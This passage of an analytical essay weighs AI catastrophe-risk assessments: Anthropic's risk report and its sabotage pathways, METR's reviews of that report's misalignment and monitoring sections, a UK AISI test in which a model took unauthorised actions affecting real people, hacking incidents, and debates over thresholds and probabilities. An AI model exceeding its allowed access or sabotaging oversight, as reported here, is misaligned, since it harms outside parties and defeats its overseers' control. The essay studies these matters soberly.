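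Taken at face value, Anthropic's claims about the listed pathways imply a "very low" risk. But the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating roughly applies Ord and colleagues' correction for the chance that an argument is flawed, in words instead of numbers.

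Like any such list, Anthropic's list of eight pathways may be incomplete. Mowshowitz doubts that ruling out those eight rules out others, especially when the company has prepared its defences with the eight in mind. He points to events at OpenAI in 2026 that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the harm there was incidental to the AI's goal, whereas Anthropic's pathways mostly describe deliberate sabotage.

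### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

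Anthropic and METR therefore gave the same rating for different reasons. An argument based on good alignment could also apply to a more capable model that the company trained in the same way, whereas an argument based on limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable.

The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact it, which the company did not use. Reviewers who see only the report can find bad reasoning in it but are unlikely to discover facts it leaves out.

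New facts emerged later that month. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had not yet examined the records of these runs when it published the August report.

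Nine in 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. Four serious incidents in 481 million records is about one in 120 million. Both figures may be correct, because they describe different models in very different situations. But neither is an obvious base rate for a powerful model with access to important systems.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to generate new evidence and publish it in enough detail for readers to judge it themselves. The weapons laboratories cannot adopt this remedy because of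 the secrecy around warheads.

### A margin without a measured threshold

Threshold policies resemble the weapons laboratories' comparison of a margin $M$ with its uncertainty $U$. For AI, $M$ would be the gap between a model's abilities and the level of ability at which it could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. $U$ would cover errors in measuring the model's abilities and uncertainty about that level.

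Only part of this is measurable. Weapon designers know from physics and old tests roughly how much energy a primary must deliver to drive the second stage. To find a similar threshold for AI, researchers would need data on how often models with different scores cause catastrophes under comparable conditions. No such catastrophe has happened, and staging one would be unacceptable. Researchers can count smaller incidents, but these also depend on safeguards and on what access people gave the model, and a relation between scores and minor break-ins might not hold for larger incidents.

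Errors in the measured part also tend to understate the danger. An AI model that solves nearly all of a test may be more capable than the test has shown, which would make the true margin smaller. Sandia's components may also be stronger than tests have shown, but that can only make their true margins larger.

The margin also shrinks quickly. If a model has a time horizon of 16 hours and experts put the danger level at 128 hours, give or take a factor of four, the model is between one and five doublings from that level. Reaching it would take 3.5 to 17 months at the recent rate, or 7 to 35 months at the older one, compared with decades in the equivalent calculation for plutonium pits.

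Under one such policy, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress from before AI helped. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk from automated research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if all 15 people in a sample say no, the true share of "yes" could be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

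Anthropic reworded the threshold before its August report and said its models had not reached it. In November, after seeing extensive internal data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but might already have crossed the threshold.

A threshold of this kind is therefore a warning level, set by judgement some way short of the danger, whereas the cliff in JASON's petrol engine example marks the point of failure itself. Setting it early is sensible when nobody knows where that point is. But a company that thinks the warning has come too early will be tempted to move the threshold, and Mowshowitz expects companies to do so.

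### Missing error bars

Published results have often omitted even the measurable part of $U$. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post on the blog Asimov's Addendum, complains that AI companies usually publish a single score without a range, including for tests of extreme risks. Asked about this, Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied that he did not know enough about AI evaluations to explain the omission, and that he imagined some of them do report uncertainty. He advised repeating the work from different starting points, which gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty, and then repeating it on different samples of the data or modeling how the data arose.

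Ted Sanders of OpenAI answered that the company does calculate error ranges internally, but that their meaning can be unclear. He gave the example of a science test with 150 questions and ten answers to each from one trained model. Suppose that the model scores 70 percent and the danger threshold is 75, so that $M$ is 5 points. If all 1,500 answers count as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1500}}\approx 1.2\text{ points}$$

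and $M/U$ is 4.2. If the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, there are really only 150 observations. The standard error is then 3.7 points and the ratio is 1.3. The first ratio would count as high confidence by the rule of thumb for new staff at Livermore, and the second would not.

Sanders's example has only one trained model, so the calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs. It also doesn't show whether a score of 75 is related to danger. Developers should publish error ranges, which are easy to compute, but a narrow range could make a poorly chosen threshold look scientific.

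### The dispute over probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. They consider three ways to make such estimates. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but there are no comparable past events for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from theory, but there is no such theory for AI. TheRemaining method is personal judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions does not show that somebody can judge tiny probabilities of unprecedented events. They point out that in the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

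They also argue that a democratic government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a number nobody can justify is not a reason. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, an approach similar to robust decision making.

One reply, as with the Shuttle, is that doing nothing is also a choice. A company that releases a model because the risk is "low" is also relying on a probability, but a vaguer one. Evidence too weak to justify restrictions cannot justify reassurance either. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a state needs a better reason to forbid something than a citizen needs to do it. That principle is fair for most activities but less convincing when the activity could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

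Another reply is that a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose that a policy costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its current level. With 8 billion people alive, it saves lives for less than $5 million each if the risk is above 1 in 400,000. Both medians from the tournament are far above that. But with stakes so high, the same calculation would justify almost any policy that somebody credits with a small effect. The decision then depends on whether the policy would reduce the risk at all, and the evidence on that is no better than the evidence on the size of the risk.

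Forecasters can also test their judgement on questions that resolve sooner. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this as more evidence that forecasts about AI are unreliable. But both groups expected slower progress than occurred, so the error does not support the low estimates of risk.

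Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no estimate of extinction risk should be the deciding factor in a costly policy. Their argument does not support treating the risk as zero, and they do not claim that it does.

### The melting ice cube

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise that the outcome is so uncertain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an endpoint can be predictable even when the path to it is not. For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They think it similarly predictable that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

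The principle is correct, and climate projection relies on something like it. But the ice cube is predictable because people know the governing law and have seen a lot of ice melt. If 20 g of ice at 0°C goes into 200 g of water at 80°C, conservation of energy gives a final temperature of about 65°C however the water swirls. If 200 g of ice goes into 20 g of water at 20°C in an insulated flask, only about 5 g melts. Someone who didn't know the law and the quantities would be guessing that the ice will melt. For AI, nobody has measured the corresponding quantities, such as how reliably training instils the intended goals.

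Defenders also point out that a chess player cannot predict the moves of a strong program but can be sure of losing to it. That confidence comes from thousands of earlier games, and from rules that fix who is playing and what counts as winning. In another of their examples, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, although nobody can say when. This prediction relies on the decay rate being constant. A constant 2 percent annual risk of an AI catastrophe would add up to 87 percent over a century, but if the risk started at 2 percent and halved every decade, the total would be 33 percent. Someone who cannot predict the path of the annual risk therefore cannot predict the endpoint either.

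A better example is flight. Long before anyone built an aircraft, people could infer from birds that objects heavier than air can fly. Human brains similarly show that intelligence is physically possible, and there is no reason to think they are the most intelligent thing that could exist. This is a sound argument that superintelligence is possible, and it does not require past cases. It does not establish what a superintelligence would want or whether people would correct its goals in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on both.

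People who expect an AI catastrophe argue that training rewards behaviour and can leave a system with goals its makers never intended. The 2026 break-ins are consistent with that, but also with the milder view that developers will find such faults and fix most of them. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where it will be next month, which observers can check. A theory of AI catastrophe would be more credible if it made similar predictions, for instance about whether serious misbehaviour becomes more or less common as models improve. Some defenders reply that today's models reveal little about a superintelligence. If so, neither the break-ins nor good behaviour by today's models is much evidence either way.
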